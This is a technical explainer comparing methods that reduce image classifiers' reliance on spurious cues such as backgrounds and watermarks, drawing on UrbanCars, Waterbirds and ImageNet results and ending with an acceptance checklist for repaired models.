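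Alavi found the same pattern on Waterbirds images with a watermark as an additional cue. Varying the background in training lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Varying the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when training varied the background, to 85.8% when it varied the watermark, and to 98.2% when it varied both.

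Routine training options can have large side effects too. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. On UrbanCars, it reduced the object loss from 11.2 to 4.8 points but raised the background loss from 15.3 to 45.0.

A small loss also doesn't guarantee a good model. Li and colleagues trained one network on equal numbers of images from all eight groups, which left only 80 of the 8,000 training images. Its object loss was 0.3 points, but its accuracy on the training mixture was 71.1%.

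### Why early errors reveal only some of the cues

Some methods try to find the shortcut without labels for it. They briefly train one network, assuming it will learn the shortcut first, and treat the images it misclassifies as exceptions to the shortcut. Just Train Twice gives those images extra weight when training a second network. EIIL uses the first network to sort the images into groups and applies Group DRO to those groups.

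Networks learn the two cues in UrbanCars, the background and the co-occurring object, at different speeds. After one pass through the training set, a standard network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6% (chance is 50%). After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The result of a repair that relies on a first network therefore depends on when that network stops training.

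| Method | Passes by the first network | Loss, unusual background | Loss, unusual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

After one training pass, most of the errors occur on images with unusual backgrounds, so the methods reduce the accuracy lost to unusual backgrounds but not the accuracy lost to unusual objects. After two passes, they reduce the object loss but increase the background loss. Li and colleagues' explanation fits the one-pass results better than the two-pass results, because a network that relies about equally on both cues should make errors on exceptions to both.

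Each loss in the table depends on 250 test images, so an accuracy of about 85% has a margin of error of more than 4 points either way. The rise in object loss from 11.2 to 13.3 points is therefore too small to mean much, but the rise to 24.7 is large enough to be meaningful.

### The same comparison on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also compared ways to reduce shortcuts on ImageNet, where the cues had not been added deliberately. They retrained only the last layer of a trained ResNet-50, using ordinary photographs and altered copies. Watermark augmentation prints random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters on training images, style augmentation changes their visual style, and background augmentation pastes objects onto backgrounds from other classes.

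| Last layer trained with | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark loss | Carton gain | Loss on stylised images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Style augmentation | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background augmentation | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

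Watermark augmentation clearly reduced reliance on watermarks, but the evidence that it or the other augmentations amplified a different shortcut is much weaker. The carton gain is measured on 50 images, so its rise from 30 to 36 points after style augmentation amounts to three images. The background gap is measured on about 4,050 images in each version of the test, so its rise from 5.19 to 5.34 points after watermark augmentation amounts to about six. Li and colleagues count both increases as amplified shortcuts, but another training run could easily produce differences of this size.

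Style augmentation could plausibly strengthen the carton shortcut, because repainting often leaves the characters legible or makes them stand out more. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on stylised images had a carton gain of 52 points, compared with 40 for a standard one. But its watermark loss over all classes was smaller (17.3 points against 26.7), so whether stylised training makes watermarks a bigger problem depends on the measure used.

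Retraining only the last layer also limits what the comparison can show, because this can change how much weight the network gives to its existing features but can't teach it new ones.

Switching to a different pre-trained model can shift errors by much more. A vision transformer pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and given a new last layer lost 19.8 points on drawings, cartoons and other renditions, compared with 50.4 for one trained on ImageNet, but its background gap was larger, at 10.4 points instead of 5.4. Adjusting all its layers on ImageNet reduced the background gap to 4.4 points but raised the loss on renditions to 29.6.

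### The Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' method, the Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, because an alteration that helps correct one shortcut may interfere with correcting another.

1. For each shortcut, create altered training images in which the cue no longer predicts the label. For UrbanCars, this means swapping in a background or an object from the other class.
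2. Train one last layer on each kind of altered image and one on the unaltered images. All of them use the same earlier layers.
3. Train an extra classifier to recognise which alteration an image has had. Its training signal doesn't reach the earlier layers, so they don't learn to detect the alterations.
4. For a new image, use the extra classifier's probabilities to weight the scores from the last layers:

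combined score for a class = Σ (probability of alteration d × score from the last layer trained on d)

If the extra classifier gives probabilities of 0.7 for an altered background, 0.2 for an altered object and 0.1 for no alteration, the last layer trained on altered backgrounds contributes 70% of the combined score.

On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fell to 2.1 points for an unusual background, 2.7 for an unusual object and 5.9 for both together. Accuracy on the training mixture was 96.7%. Most of this improvement depended on retraining the whole network. When the earlier layers were frozen, accuracy still dropped by 43.3 points if both cues were unusual.

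The weighting of the last layers matters on ImageNet, where a plain average of them had a watermark loss of 17.8 points and a carton gain of 36. A single last layer trained on all the altered images together came much closer to the full method, with a watermark loss of 6.7 points. It did better than the full method on renditions but worse on the other measures in the table, so the separate layers do seem to help.

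Developers have to know the types of shortcut in advance, though they don't need to label each image. The method does nothing specific about a cue nobody has listed, and may increase the model's reliance on it. The UrbanCars test also suits the method unusually well, because it alters training images with the same kind of cutting and pasting that produced the test images.

GRIT, a method from Bai and colleagues, also requires knowing the cues. It takes pairs of images that differ only in the background or only in the object and finds the directions in a fixed network's features along which the pairs differ most. It removes those directions before fitting the classifier. On UrbanCars, using both kinds of pair gave higher worst-group accuracy than either kind alone.

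Inaccurate edits can undo much of the benefit of such methods. Alavi's method reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars with exact edits and 72.0% with edits from an image generator, compared with 20.0% for standard training. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. Edits that change the object can sharply lower accuracy even when they are rare. In the Waterbirds test with watermarks, where Alavi varied only the background, swapping in the wrong bird in 5% of training images without changing the label lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

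### Training without a list of shortcuts

*MiMu* aims to reduce reliance on several shortcuts without requiring them to be identified. It trains two vision transformers, one after the other. The first is trained with an added penalty for confident wrong answers, because networks that follow shortcuts tend to be overconfident. The second learns from the true labels and the first model's predicted probabilities. During this second stage, the method hides a random 10% of image positions from the second model's attention and keeps its attention to the rest similar to the first model's.

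The main image test uses ImageNet-9 with a different copyright word, such as "License" or "Private", printed on the training images of each class.

| Test images | Standard training | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Random background | 77.1% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Random watermark | 73.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Both random | 74.2% | 77.9% | 78.7% |

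Accuracy improved on all three altered tests and hardly changed on ordinary images, so the results show no sign that reducing reliance on one cue increased errors from the other. But most of the gain came from the first stage, which only changes the training penalty. The second stage added less than a point on two of the altered tests and slightly lowered accuracy on the third.

A further test used 200 ImageNet classes with a web address printed on the training images of each class. Accuracy on renditions with the wrong address rose from 38.2% to 42.1%. This is weak evidence about watermarks, because the wrong address had lowered the standard network's accuracy by only 0.6 points. *MiMu* presents the method as a way to reduce shortcuts, not eliminate them, and acknowledges that the method works less well when two shortcuts are combined. The method is a reasonable option when the cues are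 unknown, but its gains of 3 to 7 points are far smaller than those of the Last Layer Ensemble on UrbanCars.

### Cues that spread through the network

A correction inside a network can fail because the cue's influence has already spread. Wang and Lu measured when this happens by replacing the activity at the cue's location, one layer at a time, with activity from a copy of the image without the cue. They calculated how much of the cue's effect each replacement undid:

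share undone = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score for the copy)

If the original image scores 8 for a class and the copy scores 5, a replacement that lowers the score from 8 to 5.6 has undone 80% of the cue's effect, and one that lowers it only to 7.7 has undone 10%. Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" once the replacement undoes no more than 20% of its effect for three layers in a row. This happened for 86% to 93% of the cues they tested on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

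The title of their paper says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", which refers to removal at a later layer inside the network. A network can't use a cue that is missing from its input image. Some lock-in is expected because convolutional networks and transformers both combine information from different places as an image passes through them. Replacing a larger area delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it.

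Wang and Lu's repair, Evidence Reset, chooses a layer before lock-in for each image. At that layer, it blanks out the activity at the cue's location and fills it in from the surrounding activity. The results below are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on UrbanCars.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy when both cues match |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.7% | 98.3% |
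| Last Layer Ensemble | 72.1% | 96.2% |
| Cue removed from the image | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 73.9% | 96.1% |
| Evidence Reset | 77.3% | 96.5% |

The third row is hard to interpret. Evidence Reset is trained to match the network's output for an image without the cue, so removing the cue from the image should give exactly that output. Removing it left a difference equal to 41% of the cue's original effect, so the removal in this comparison must have differed from the one used to define the training target.

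Evidence Reset also needs someone to mark where the cue is in every image, and it normally corrects one cue at a time. A developer who has those locations could instead use them to vary the cue during training.

These scores shouldn't be compared with those from other studies. Standard training on UrbanCars has a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% here and 20.0% in Alavi's experiments. That difference is larger than the gap between Evidence Reset and the Last Layer Ensemble.

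### An acceptance check

Before replacing a model with a repaired version, developers can run these checks in order.

1. *Measure the current model on every known cue.* Test each cue alone and in combination with the others, using the appropriate control edits. Record the model's scores as well as its answers. In one of Alavi's experiments with eight planted cues, a test that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, because the other seven cues outvoted the altered one. A test based on scores found all eight. Train the current model several times if possible, to see how much the results vary by chance.
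2. *Make one change.* Keep the training data, training length and other settings the same, so that any difference comes from the repair. If the repair uses edited images, have a person inspect a random sample. Decide now how much accuracy the model may lose on any group.
3. *Test every cue again on the same images.* Include the cues that the repair wasn't meant to affect, and report the accuracy of every group as well as the losses. With background labels alone, Group DRO raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds by 8.6 points and lowered it on unusual objects by 17.4. That would be a poor trade for a model that will meet both equally often. If another cue's loss has grown, swap that cue alone to see whether its effect on the score has grown too.
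4. *Check ordinary accuracy.* Report it for each class, because a small average drop can hide a large one in a single class.
5. *Test on natural photographs that nobody has edited.* They should come from the place where the model will work, and nobody should have used them to choose the repair or its settings. A model trained on pasted images may have learned to cope with pasting, which would improve its results in the third step but not on real photographs. If the model fails and the developers change it in response, they need a new set of photographs for the next attempt.
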